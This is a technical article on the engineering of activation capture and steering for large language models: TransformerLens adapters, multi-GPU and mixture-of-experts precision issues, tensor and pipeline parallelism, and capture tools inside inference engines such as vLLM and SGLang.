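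HookedTransformer could start a run in the middle of the model, which saves time in patching experiments that change only late layers. The bridge wraps Hugging Face's code, which controls the loop over layers, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists starting at a later layer as not implemented. The bridge can still stop a run early. It can also return the activations for a generated answer, which it gets by running the finished text through the model once more rather than collecting them token by token.

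Larson claims support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, and by June TransformerLens listed more than 50 architecture families. The architecture count is more informative than the model count, because most of the 9,000 are Hugging Face models that share an architecture with an existing adapter. Meyer described the beta's coverage of almost 5,000 models as "hypothetical support". The library records separately whether a model is supported and whether anyone has verified it, and the project is still adding verified models in *TransformerBridge Models*.

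New adapters now arrive much faster. The TransformerLens commit log (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) shows that a single batch added more than thirty in summer 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author. The log is also the best evidence on fidelity, because it records what went wrong.

The bridge's simplest attention component passes everything to Hugging Face's code and hooks only the input and output. Other components recompute attention in the library's own code to expose scores and patterns, which can again introduce differences from the original model. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the library's code applied Llama's form of rotary embedding instead of the one Baidu uses. Some logits were off by as much as 13.6, enough to make an extremely unlikely next token the most likely one. The developers measured and fixed the error before recording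 the adapter as verified.

Two other bugs were already in the library. Its code for DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention ignored a rotary setting that the model uses by default. The wrappers also stayed in training mode after loading, which left dropout on. Dropout zeroes random activations, so any model with a non-zero dropout setting could give different results each time.

Automated tests compare each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. Researchers who make this comparison themselves also need to give both programs the same tokens. TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text token by default, even for models trained without one. Qwen2.5-VL has no such token, and the library put an end-of-turn marker at the start instead. Because that marker signals the end of a turn, the model produced nothing until the developers changed the default for that model. Printing the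 tokens before comparing two libraries takes a few seconds and catches this kind of error.

### Several GPUs and large models

According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, HookedTransformer's multi-GPU support was "still experimental" in version 2.14, and version 2.15 improved compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B. TransformerBridge launched without a multi-GPU option, but its loading function now accepts `n_devices`, `device_map` and `max_memory`. TransformerLens' migration guide is out of date on this point and still describes multi-GPU support as unsettled.

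With `n_devices=4`, the bridge uses Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for placing models on hardware, to get a "balanced" placement over four GPUs, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*. Accelerate gives each GPU a share of the modules and moves activations from one GPU to the next during a run. Each module stays whole, so hooks work as they do on one GPU. Cached activations stay on their layer's GPU unless the user chooses another location, so code that subtracts one layer's activations from another's must first put both on the same device.

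It is less certain how large a model the bridge can handle in practice. It loads weights at 32 bits by default, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes 280 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. A user can also load a quantized model through Hugging Face and pass it to the bridge. According to the commit log, the adapter for the MiniMax-M2 models, which have more than 100 billion parameters, matched Hugging Face perfectly on a tiny model with random weights, but tests of the real models are awaiting larger hardware. A tiny model is a fair test of whether the adapter connects the right parts, but it can't reveal problems with memory, communication between GPUs or rounding errors that build up over many layers. The software has no stated upper limit on model size, but a researcher who uses it on a model of several hundred billion parameters will probably be the first to test it seriously at that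 size.

Such a test may also uncover faults in the model's own code. In *Multi-GPU inference requires 6 patches to modeling_zaya.py*, the user trohrbaugh found six places where the Hugging Face code for a 74-billion-parameter model from Zyphra assumed a single GPU. Zyphra thanked the user and recommended running the model in vLLM, an inference engine, instead. This suits people who only want text, but a library that wraps the Hugging Face version may depend on code that is the developer's lowest priority.

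### Mixture-of-experts models

A small rounding difference usually stays small in a dense model, but the router in a mixture-of-experts model can magnify it. Mistral's Mixtral model sends each token to the two experts with the highest router scores out of eight. Suppose the second- and third-ranked experts score 2.6012 and 2.6009. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so adding the same products in a different order can change which expert ranks second. The token then goes through a different expert, whose output may be very different, and every later layer receives the altered result.

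TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, for Mixtral at half precision, the absolute error of the logits relative to the default model had a standard deviation of around 0.002. An error of that size changes the odds between two tokens by about 0.2%, too little to matter in most experiments. But the same standard deviation could come from small errors on every token or from large errors on a few tokens that were routed to a different expert. Such routing changes are probably more common in models like Kimi K3, whose router chooses among far more experts and should therefore have more near-ties.

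The same page suggests either leaving the weights unprocessed, which adds no overhead and is now the default, or raising the precision. Higher precision makes ties rarer but doubles the memory. At 32 bits, DeepSeek-V3 would need 2.7 TB for its weights, which would take 34 H100 GPUs to hold.

TransformerBridge avoids part of the problem by handing the whole block of experts to Hugging Face's code, which also does the routing. This makes the experts harder to study, because for several of these models the hooks cover the block's input and output but not the neurons of a single expert. The Llama 4 adapter also captures the router's scores, from which a researcher can work out which experts each token went to. When comparing two libraries, or the same library at two precisions, it makes sense to compare the routing choices before the activations, because vectors from different experts need not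 match.

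## Reading activations from a model split across GPUs

When Accelerate spreads a model over several GPUs, each layer stays whole and the GPUs take turns, so most of them are idle at any moment. Software built for speed divides the work so that all the GPUs compute at once. A hook then reads only what its own GPU holds, which may be a piece of the activation that the researcher wants. Engineers split models in three main ways:

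- Tensor parallelism cuts each layer's weight matrices into pieces. All the GPUs work on the same layer at the same time, each with its own piece.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or machine a run of whole layers and passes the residual stream from one to the next.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and the software sends every token to the GPUs that have the experts it needs.

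Large models often combine tensor and pipeline parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits on 16 GPUs in two machines, with tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between them. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange data in every layer, which works well over the fast links inside a machine but badly over the slower network between machines. Each layer is therefore split across the eight GPUs of one machine, as it is when an 8-bit copy runs on a single eight-GPU server.

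### One layer on eight GPUs

The usual way of cutting up a transformer layer comes from NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* (2019). Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, write it out for an MLP with a first matrix $A$ and a second matrix $B$. They split $A$ by columns and $B$ by rows. With eight GPUs and the input $x$ written as a row, GPU number $i$ computes

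$$y_i = \sigma(xA_i), \qquad z_i = y_i B_i,$$

and the MLP's output is $z = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_8$.

Each column of $A$ belongs to one neuron, so splitting $A$ by columns lets each GPU compute its own neurons completely. Splitting $A$ by rows would give each GPU only part of every neuron's input, and the GPUs would have to add the parts before applying $\sigma$, because $\sigma(a+b)$ is generally different from $\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$. The extra matrix in Llama's MLP is also split by columns.

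For one token in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the steps are:

1. All eight GPUs start with the same complete residual vector of 16,384 numbers, and each normalises its own copy.
2. Each GPU computes the queries for 16 of the 128 attention heads, plus one of the eight shared sets of keys and values. Its 16 heads produce 2,048 numbers.
3. Each GPU multiplies those 2,048 numbers by its rows of attention's last matrix. The result has 16,384 numbers but includes only what its own 16 heads contribute.
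4. The GPUs add their eight results together and each receives the total, an operation called an all-reduce. Each GPU then adds the total to its copy of the residual stream.
5. The MLP works the same way. Each GPU computes 6,656 of the 53,248 neurons and multiplies them by its rows of the last matrix, which gives it a partial sum of 16,384 numbers. A second all-reduce completes the output.

### What goes wrong before the addition

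A partial sum has the same shape as the finished vector, so code that captures it by mistake runs without an error. Suppose the eight GPUs hold 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.1 at one position in the MLP output. The true value is their sum, 0.4. A hook on the fifth GPU reads −0.4, which has the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

A probe trained on such vectors may still score well, because 6,656 neurons carry a lot of information about the text. The mistake could go unnoticed until someone runs the probe on a copy of the model split over four GPUs, where the partial sums are different.

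Writing activations has a similar problem. If a researcher adds a steering vector $v$ to the MLP output on every GPU before the all-reduce, the result is $z + 8v$. In the example, adding 0.1 at that position turns 0.4 into 1.2 instead of 0.5. vLLM avoids the same error with the bias, a fixed offset that some models add after a matrix multiplication. It adds the bias on the first GPU only because, according to a comment in the code, the bias would otherwise be added more than once.

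After the all-reduce, the rule is reversed, and a change must be made on all eight GPUs because each has its own copy of the residual stream. If only one copy were changed, 16 heads in the next layer would use the steered vector and 112 would use the original. The output would match neither the steered model's nor the ordinary model's, and again there would be no error message.

Some interventions work either before or after the GPUs' partial sums are added, provided that all eight GPUs apply them. Setting the output to zero works because eight zeros add up to zero. Removing a vector's component along a chosen direction also works, because removing it from each partial sum and then adding the results gives the same vector as removing it from the total. Any intervention that depends on the length of the complete vector, such as scaling a steering vector to match it, must come after the addition.

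Editing individual neurons causes a different kind of mistake. Neuron 3,000 is only on the first GPU, but each GPU numbers its own neurons from 0 to 6,655. A hook that sets "neuron 3,000" on every GPU therefore changes eight unrelated neurons (3,000, 9,656, 16,312 and so on) without raising an error. The same request for neuron 10,000 fails with an error. The correct edit for neuron 10,000 is to neuron 3,344 on the second GPU.

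### Rules for reading and writing

PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor* has names for the three possibilities. A tensor is replicated if every GPU has all of it, sharded if each has a slice, and partial if the GPUs still have to add their values. The library can attach these labels to tensors and do the necessary communication itself. vLLM's layers pass plain tensors without labels, so the researcher has to know which case applies. For Llama 3.1 405B on eight GPUs, the rules are:

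| Activation | On each GPU | To read it | To write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, and attention or MLP output after the all-reduce | A complete copy | Copy it from any one GPU | Make the same change on all eight |
| Attention or MLP output before the all-reduce | A partial sum | Add all eight | Add a vector on one GPU only |
| Queries, attention patterns, head outputs | 16 of 128 heads | Copy from the head's GPU, or join all eight | Change it on the head's GPU |
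| Keys and values | One of eight sets | Copy from the set's GPU, or join all eight | Change it on that GPU, which affects 16 heads |
| MLP neurons | 6,656 of 53,248 | Copy from the neuron's GPU, or join all eight | Change it on the neuron's GPU |
| Scores for the vocabulary | 16,032 of 128,256 | Join all eight | Change it on the token's GPU |

The software determines whether a hook runs before or after the all-reduce. By default, vLLM does the all-reduce inside the module that holds the MLP's last matrix, so a forward hook on that module reads the finished output. With `reduce_results=False`, the same hook reads a partial sum.

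The last row of the table matters for the logit lens. If one GPU projects a residual vector with only its own piece of the output matrix, the lens returns the highest-scoring of 16,032 tokens, and the token with the highest score overall is probably on another GPU. The full list of scores may never be in one place during ordinary serving. AWS's documentation for running models on its own AI chips describes picking the top token across all the pieces without joining them.

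Joining the pieces during the run takes time, and every GPU in the group has to take part. If a hook on the first GPU tries to collect the other seven pieces and the other GPUs don't run the matching code, the program hangs. It is often simpler to save each GPU's slice to its own file and join the files after the run. For the MLP neurons of a 2,048-token prompt, that means eight files of about 3.4 GB each. Saving the residual stream from every GPU, however, produces eight identical copies.

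However, the residual stream isn't always replicated. With sequence parallelism, an addition to tensor parallelism, each GPU holds only part of the prompt's tokens between exchanges. AWS uses sequence parallelism during prefill. For a 2,048-token prompt on eight GPUs, the first GPU would hold tokens 1 to 256, so code that saves "the last token" from it would save token 256 instead of token 2,048.

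Most of these mistakes can be caught by checking that the residual stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the attention and MLP outputs. If a captured output is only a partial sum, the two sides differ by far more than rounding error. For interventions, comparing the residual stream on two GPUs after the edit shows whether both received it.

### Layers on different machines

Under pipeline parallelism, each complete activation exists only on the machine that has its layer. If two machines share the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B equally, the residual stream after layer 30 is on the first machine and the residual stream after layer 100 is on the second. Only one vector per token, 32 KB at 16 bits, has to cross the network between them. *Cascadia* (2026), a system for generating text, runs a 975-billion-parameter model called Inkling on eleven personal computers, each with six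 consecutive layers. Capturing the residual stream at every layer of that model would require collecting it from all eleven computers.

Matching the saved pieces is harder than collecting them. To keep every machine busy, the software divides its work into small batches, and the second machine processes one batch while the first starts the next, an arrangement Meta's engineers tested with two batches at a time. Two machines can therefore save activations from different texts at the same moment, so each saved vector needs a label with its request, token position and layer. The layer label should be the layer's number in the whole model, because some software may count from zero on each machine. The layers on a machine aren't necessarily consecutive. Narayanan and colleagues describe a training schedule in which one device has layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the next has 3, 4, 11 and 12.

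An intervention on an early layer needs no extra work because the changed residual stream passes to the next machine as usual, but methods that combine distant layers do need extra work. The output matrix is normally on the last machine, so a logit lens on layer 20 requires either sending that layer's activations there or keeping a second copy of the matrix on the first machine, which takes 4.2 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. Copying an activation from layer 30 into layer 100 requires sending it over the network before the second machine reaches layer 100.

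### Tokens scattered among experts

Activations are harder to read from mixture-of-experts models because their location depends on the token. Each mixture layer in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. If the routed experts were split evenly across 32 GPUs, each GPU would hold eight. After attention, the router picks a token's experts. In a step called dispatch, the software then sends copies of the token's 7,168-number vector to the GPUs that hold those experts. In the next step, called combine, it returns the experts' outputs to the token's original GPU, multiplies each by a weight from the router, and adds them up.

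*Communicate the Change* (2026) reports that when a model's experts are spread across 32 GPUs in four machines, a token's vector goes to an average of 2.73 of the three other machines.

Before an expert runs, the software groups together all the vectors meant for it. A hook inside the expert receives a matrix whose rows come from many different texts, in an order that changes with every pass. The rows don't show which token they belong to. That information is in a separate list of positions, which the software uses to put the outputs back in order and which a capture tool has to save as well. To rebuild what happened to one token in one mixture layer, a researcher needs:

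- the token's residual vector before and after the layer
- the router's choice of experts and the weight it gave each one
- the list of positions, to find the token's row on each GPU
- the neuron activations or outputs from up to eight experts, and from the shared expert

Over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, that can mean close to 500 expert records for a single token. An expert's output also has to be captured before it leaves the expert's machine. In the scheme that *Communicate the Change* describes, each machine adds up its own experts' outputs and sends back only the sum, which doesn't show what each expert contributed.

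To change a neuron in an expert for a given token, the researcher edits that token's row on the GPU that holds the expert. The row exists only if the router sent the token to that expert. A steering vector added before the router can change which experts the router picks, so a comparison of steered and unsteered runs should include the routing from both.

The rule that one GPU has the complete residual stream can fail in these models too. *SigmaTrace* (2026), a study of network traffic, served DeepSeek-V3 on 16 GPUs in four machines with data-parallel attention, so different GPUs handled attention for different requests. A tool that captured only from the first GPU would miss most of the requests there. Across 200 chat requests, the busiest machine sent 2.13 times as much data as the least busy one, probably because it processed more tokens. A capture buffer sized for the average machine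 could therefore overflow on the busiest.

### A logit lens on four GPUs

Desai and colleagues built their logit-lens system for tensor-parallel models. It runs on one server with four 48 GB NVIDIA A6000 GPUs and uses DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for running models on several GPUs. They tested it on five dense models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama 3.1 70B.

The system wraps each chosen layer in code that copies activations as the model generates text. At every step, it keeps only the newest token's vector for each layer and site. The KV cache works as normal, so each new token takes a single pass through the model, with the vocabulary projection left to the end. The system doesn't capture activations for the prompt's tokens, so it can't show how a model processes a long document.

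Desai and colleagues report up to 41 times the throughput of a baseline, based on Llama 3.1 8B generating 100 tokens in 4 seconds instead of 166. The baseline, their reimplementation of an existing tool called LogitLens4LLMs, reruns the model for every layer it examines. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the reruns alone could account for most of the difference. A more useful comparison would be the same model on the same GPUs with capture switched off, which would show how much capture slows generation, but none of their tables includes one. They also report a sevenfold memory saving without a table to support it.

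Several details suggest the paper needed more checking. The caption of its throughput table still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results". The abstract claims 20 to 100 tokens per second, while the tables show about 17 to 28. The time for a 1,500-token run on the 70B model is 61.3 seconds in a table and 75 seconds in the text. The steering results list layers 35 and 62 for the 8B model, which doesn't have that many layers.

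The paper also doesn't specify whether its steering vectors were added before or after the all-reduce. If each of four GPUs added the full vector before the all-reduce, the vector would be four times too strong. The reported effect would grow steadily with the chosen strength in either case, so the results don't show where the vectors were added.

The design is sensible, and the published code lets others repeat the measurements. The tests are weaker evidence about frontier-scale models. Llama 3.1 70B is about a sixth of the size of the 405B model and fits in one server, and none of the five models has experts, so the tests don't involve pipeline stages or routed tokens.

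### Capture across several machines

The clearest demonstration on a model split between machines comes from *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute. It follows the rules for a replicated residual stream: it steers on every GPU in a tensor-parallel group and captures from the first one only. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on machines with four H100 GPUs each:

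| Model | Parameters | Machines | Pipeline stages | GPUs per stage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5, at 8 bits | 745 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4:26 |

A researcher with 16 to 20 GPUs can thus test probes on models of this size in minutes. The developers give no times for the same runs without capture, so these figures don't show how much capture slows a run across machines. They list expert parallelism as supported but report results only for pipeline and tensor parallelism.

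*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, runs Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on one machine with eight GPUs rather than splitting it between machines. Goodfire captured the residual stream of one layer just after the MLP's output had been added. Every GPU has the complete vector at that point, so the engineers didn't have to write code to join pieces from different GPUs. One machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines, each with its own copy of the model, could process three billion tokens in about six hours.

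Both projects capture only the residual stream, which is the easiest activation to read from a split model. The residual stream is enough for many probes, for steering and for training sparse autoencoders. A study of single neurons or experts at this scale would still need its own code to find and match the pieces.

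## Capturing activations inside inference engines

Hooks on plain PyTorch code are fine for a few prompts, but generating a lot of text this way is slow. By default, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs a fixed batch of prompts until the longest answer ends, so an answer of 20 tokens keeps its slot in the batch while another runs to 2,000. Python also launches each small GPU program separately, and the GPU often finishes one before Python has launched the next. The user has to use trial and error to find the largest batch that fits in memory.

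Inference engines remove most of these delays. vLLM's optimisations include continuous batching, paged memory for keys and values, recorded GPU graphs, fused kernels and chunked prompts. Each can make an ordinary hook fail or return the wrong numbers.

### Many requests in one tensor

With continuous batching, the engine builds a new batch before every pass, and waiting requests replace those that have just finished. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how the engine joins all the tokens in the batch, from prompts and from answers in progress, into one tensor with one row per token.

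Suppose two users are each generating an answer when a third sends a 500-token prompt. The next forward pass has 502 rows, one for each of the first two users and 500 for the third. A hook that adds a steering vector to the whole tensor steers all three users' text. To find one user's rows, a tool needs the engine's list of boundaries (here 0, 1, 2 and 502) and the matching list of requests. *vLLM-Lens* reads both lists and applies each operation only to the rows of its own request, so steered and ordinary requests can share a batch.

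Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them in successive passes so that it doesn't delay other requests. If the engine splits a 10,000-token prompt into pieces of 2,048 tokens, the hook runs five times, and the last row corresponds to the prompt's final token only on the fifth run. Code that keeps the last row from the first run saves the activation for token 2,048 instead.

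A hook can save the wrong activation even for a single short prompt. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes code for a hook for Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM that saves the last row of a layer's output to a file. Each forward pass overwrites the file, so if the answer is longer than one token, the file ends up with a vector from the answer instead of the prompt.

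The same hook keeps only the first of the two tensors that the layer returns. *VERS* (2026), a steering method that also runs in vLLM, explains that vLLM stores the hidden state and the residual separately and that their sum is the full residual stream. vLLM delays the addition so that one kernel can do it together with the next normalisation. In Llama, the first tensor is the MLP's output, so the hook saves only that output and omits the rest of the residual stream. The saved tensor has the same shape as the full residual stream, and no error appears.

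### Tokens that the model never runs

vLLM divides the KV cache into small blocks, with room for perhaps 16 tokens each, and gives a request more blocks as its text grows. The keys of one request can therefore be scattered over GPU memory, and code that copies them needs the table listing that request's blocks. It also has to finish before the engine gives the blocks to someone else. The engine reserves most of the free GPU memory for this cache at startup, so a hook that leaves its copies on the GPU soon runs out of space.

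Prefix caching lets requests share blocks. If two prompts start with the same tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same, so the engine reuses them instead of running the model on those tokens again. A hook therefore captures no activations for the shared tokens in the second request. If 1,000 prompts share a 3,000-token instruction and each adds 50 tokens of its own, a hook gets about 3,050 vectors for the first prompt and about 50 for each of the others.

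SGLang, another widely used engine, has had this problem. In the discussion of SGLang's *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user reported sending the same prompt to the model QwQ-32B several times and getting back a hidden state for only one token.

Steering makes shared blocks riskier, because keys and values computed from a steered residual stream carry the effect of the steering. If an unsteered request reuses them, comparing the two requests no longer isolates that effect. Blum and colleagues' system can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. The simplest fix is to turn off prefix caching, which requires extra computation.

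### Recorded graphs

A CUDA graph is a recording of the GPU programs in a forward pass, which the engine can start with one command instead of hundreds. vLLM makes these recordings at startup by running the model on dummy input, once for each batch size, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026). If a batch falls between two recorded sizes, the engine pads it to the larger one. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch of 31 tokens runs in the graph for 32. A captured tensor can therefore include padding rows that don't correspond to any token in a request.

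Replaying a graph runs the recorded GPU programs but not the Python code around them. A Python hook present at startup may run once, on dummy data, and a hook attached later doesn't run during replay. *CoRun* notes that engines commonly use graphs to generate answers and ordinary execution to process prompts. A hook can therefore capture activations for the whole prompt but for none of the tokens in the answer.

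Setting `enforce_eager=True` in vLLM turns off the graphs so that hooks work again, but it slows generation. SGLang has a less drastic option that runs marked functions in Python between recorded segments. EasySteer, a steering library for vLLM, splits the graph in a similar way for its more complex interventions, and Blum and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 39%.

It is faster to make the capture a GPU operation and record it with the other operations. Each replay then copies the activation to a fixed address, where other software can collect it. But the operation has to exist before the recording, so without special support, adding one means restarting the engine. Restarting took Blum and colleagues 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B.

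### Fused kernels and attention weights

A capture can also change the model's output slightly. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. At 16 bits, capturing the residual stream, values or MLP activations left the output bit-for-bit identical. Capturing queries or keys changed it, because the hook split a fused kernel and the GPU then rounded intermediate results it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. The difference disappeared at 32 bits.

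Attention weights are harder to get, because the fused kernel never writes them to GPU memory. One solution is to save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for a few heads afterwards. Blum and colleagues instead changed the kernel so that it keeps only the large weights. The kernel works through the keys in blocks. If $s_k$ is a query's score for key $k$ and there are $n$ keys in total, the final weight of key $c$ can't exceed its share of the first $j$ keys:

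$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k \le n} e^{s_k}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k \le j} e^{s_k}}.$$

A key whose share is already below a threshold $\tau$ can only fall further, so the kernel drops it. After the last block, a second kernel computes the exact weights of the remaining keys and discards any key whose weight is below $\tau$. A query's weights sum to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can reach the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, at most 100 keys remain per token and head, however long the text.

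On Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token inputs, this kernel lowered throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the weights. It misses any effect that a head spreads in small amounts over hundreds of tokens.

### Differences between batches

The same prompt can give slightly different activations depending on what else is in the batch, because GPU programs may add up a long sum in a different order for different batch sizes. *CoRun* proposes padding to make an engine's results repeatable.

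These differences are usually tiny, but they can flip a close choice between two tokens, or between two experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Before comparing steered and unsteered answers, a researcher should run the unsteered prompt several times in busy batches to learn how much the output varies without steering.

### Tools for vLLM

Several groups have built capture tools that deal with at least some of these problems:

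| Tool | Built by | Can read | Can change | Parallelism | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | UK AI Security Institute | Residual stream | Residual stream | Tensor and pipeline; also lists expert and data | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion parameters |
| vLLM Hook v1 | IBM Research | Hidden states, queries, keys | Hidden states | Tensor | Granite 3.1 8B |
| NNsight's vLLM runtime | NNsight team | Module inputs and outputs | The same | Tensor | OPT-30B |
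| OrigaMI | Technion, Israel | Eight places in each layer | Most of the same places | Tensor | Mistral Large, 123 billion parameters |
| DMI-Lib | University of Maryland | Most tensors in the model | Nothing | Tensor | Qwen3-14B |

Alan Cooney developed vLLM-Lens, a plugin for capturing and steering activations in vLLM. Users add extra settings to an ordinary vLLM request to name the layers to capture, or to supply a steering vector with its layers, token positions and strength. The plugin attaches its hooks when they are first needed. It moves captured activations to CPU memory, compresses them losslessly and returns them with the answer. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer, so the plugin trims the extra activations. It works with Inspect, a framework for testing models, so a researcher can question a model and run probes on it in the same session. Capturing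 other activations, such as MLP neurons, requires changing the plugin's source code.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's tool for running activation-based methods in deployed models. The tool has three components: one captures hidden states, one captures queries and keys, and one steers the model. A configuration file specifies where they act. In the published example, the file lists 41 attention heads of Granite 3.1 8B, which the tool uses to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. The tool saves queries and keys, then computes how much those heads attend to the original instruction.

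Version 1, from November 2026, records its operations in the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues say the overhead during generation is small but give no figure. In IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, Ko described "almost no additional cost". Yu and colleagues measured much larger overhead in version 0. With one request per second, capture raised the time to the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252, and later tokens took five to eight times as long. They were saving the hidden states of every layer, a much heavier load than a few attention heads, and version 0 stopped the model for every copy. Version 1 should be much faster, but it still needs to be measured under the same load.

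NNsight is the most flexible of these tools. In version 0.8.4 of *nnsight*, also from November 2026, users can write code that does any calculation on one layer's output and writes the result into a later layer. When several prompts share a batch, each gets its own block of code, which receives only that prompt's rows. The package includes a runtime for vLLM, so researchers can write code in the same style they use for small models. When the vLLM-Lens developers compared the tools, they listed the runtime as supporting tensor parallelism but not pipeline parallelism. They also ran the OPT-30B test, so the table probably understates what the runtime can handle.

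Only vLLM-Lens has results at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5. The other tools may work on such models, but nobody has yet shown graph-based capture working on a model that spans several machines.

### Hidden states from the engines themselves

vLLM has been able to save hidden states without a plugin since version 0.18.0. The main purpose was faster text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so training them requires a large collection of these states.

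Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* how vLLM's hidden-state extraction reuses existing parts of the engine. vLLM loads a dummy draft model whose attention layer only writes the hidden states it receives into its own section of the KV cache. A connector originally built to move KV data then saves that section to a file. For four layers of Qwen3-8B and an 8,000-token prompt, the file is 268 MB, too big to return in an ordinary response. vLLM stores the hidden states in blocks, as it does keys and values, so prefix caching should not leave any tokens without their hidden states.

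Captured activations take space from the KV cache. For Llama 3.1 405B, capturing one layer adds about 6% to the memory each token uses there, and capturing all 126 would greatly reduce the number of requests the engine could serve at once. *vLLM.hook* lists this as a disadvantage and says IBM's tool avoids it while returning equivalent values.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the feature's documentation, also mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and offline analysis of model internals. The first version saved only the prompt's hidden states, and the documentation now has an option to include the answer's. Schmitt-Ulms says the design works with chunked prefill, but the documentation tells users to switch chunked prefill off, and that is the safer instruction to follow. vLLM's *Speculators v0.5.0* (2026), a library for training draft models, uses the feature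 both for saving states to disk in advance and for producing them during training.

vLLM's built-in feature captures only hidden states and can't change activations. *Beyond Hidden States*, from DMI-Lib's developer ProjectDMX, compares the feature with DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B. vLLM saved 37 tensors per request, while DMI-Lib made about 438 captures per pass and collected 13 times as much data per token. The extra data is useless for a probe on the residual stream, and with the built-in feature researchers don't have to maintain a plugin.

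SGLang has a similar option, `--enable-return-hidden-states`, which puts the hidden states in the response. Besides the cached-prompt problem, an SGLang user reported in 2025 that hidden states in a batch went to the wrong requests, although a batch of one worked. To test a current version for both faults, a user can send two different prompts together, send each alone with prefix caching off, and check that the vectors match.

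### How fast the tools are

The vLLM-Lens developers compared their tool with others by using each to generate 1,000 answers with Meta's OPT-30B on one GPU, capturing the residual stream of one layer at every token. The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and the tests ran on the Isambard cluster in Britain, whose machines have four H100s each. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than version 0.6.3 of NNsight's vLLM runtime and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture.

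NNsight's vLLM runtime was thus slower than plain Transformers, even though it ran on the faster engine. The vLLM-Lens developers attributed this mostly to faults that the NNsight team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the fixed version, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The 10.6 figure is for the old version, so the gap is probably much smaller today.

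The developers also caution that they tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may favour it, but they expect a larger advantage in realistic audits, where one batch mixes probes, steering and ordinary questions. OPT-30B takes about 60 GB at 16 bits, which leaves little room for a batch on one GPU, so the comparison probably also favours engines that manage memory well. The advantage over Transformers may differ for a small model.

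Blum and colleagues later compared other tools on Llama 3.1 8B, using A100 GPUs. Steering a single layer with NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154% over plain vLLM. The increase was 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with their own system. They didn't include vLLM-Lens, and like the Institute's developers, they were comparing their own software with competitors. Both groups nevertheless found that research libraries are several times slower than a capture tool built into the engine.

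### Copying and waiting

The remaining cost comes partly from moving activations to ordinary memory and partly from interrupting the engine. Yu and colleagues separated the two on Qwen3-1.7B in Hugging Face's software. The figures are the extra time per step compared with running the model without capture:

| Method | Processing prompts | Generating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers' built-in output | 106% | 11% |
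| PyTorch hooks | 114% | 117% |
| DMI-Lib, without its GPU buffer | 22% | 64% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Transformers' built-in output barely disrupts the computation, but the model has to wait while the data moves. The wait is long for prompts, which produce many activations at once. Without its buffer, DMI-Lib uses Python hooks, and nearly all of the extra time comes from losing the optimised execution path. The full version quickly copies each activation into a buffer on the GPU, and a separate thread moves the data out while the model continues.

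vLLM itself increasingly depends on the GPU never having to wait for Python. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a redesign in which the processor prepares the next pass while the GPU runs the current one, and the list of request boundaries stays on the GPU. A hook that calls `.cpu()` stops the processor until the GPU catches up, which undoes this overlap. IBM's version 1 uses the new design.

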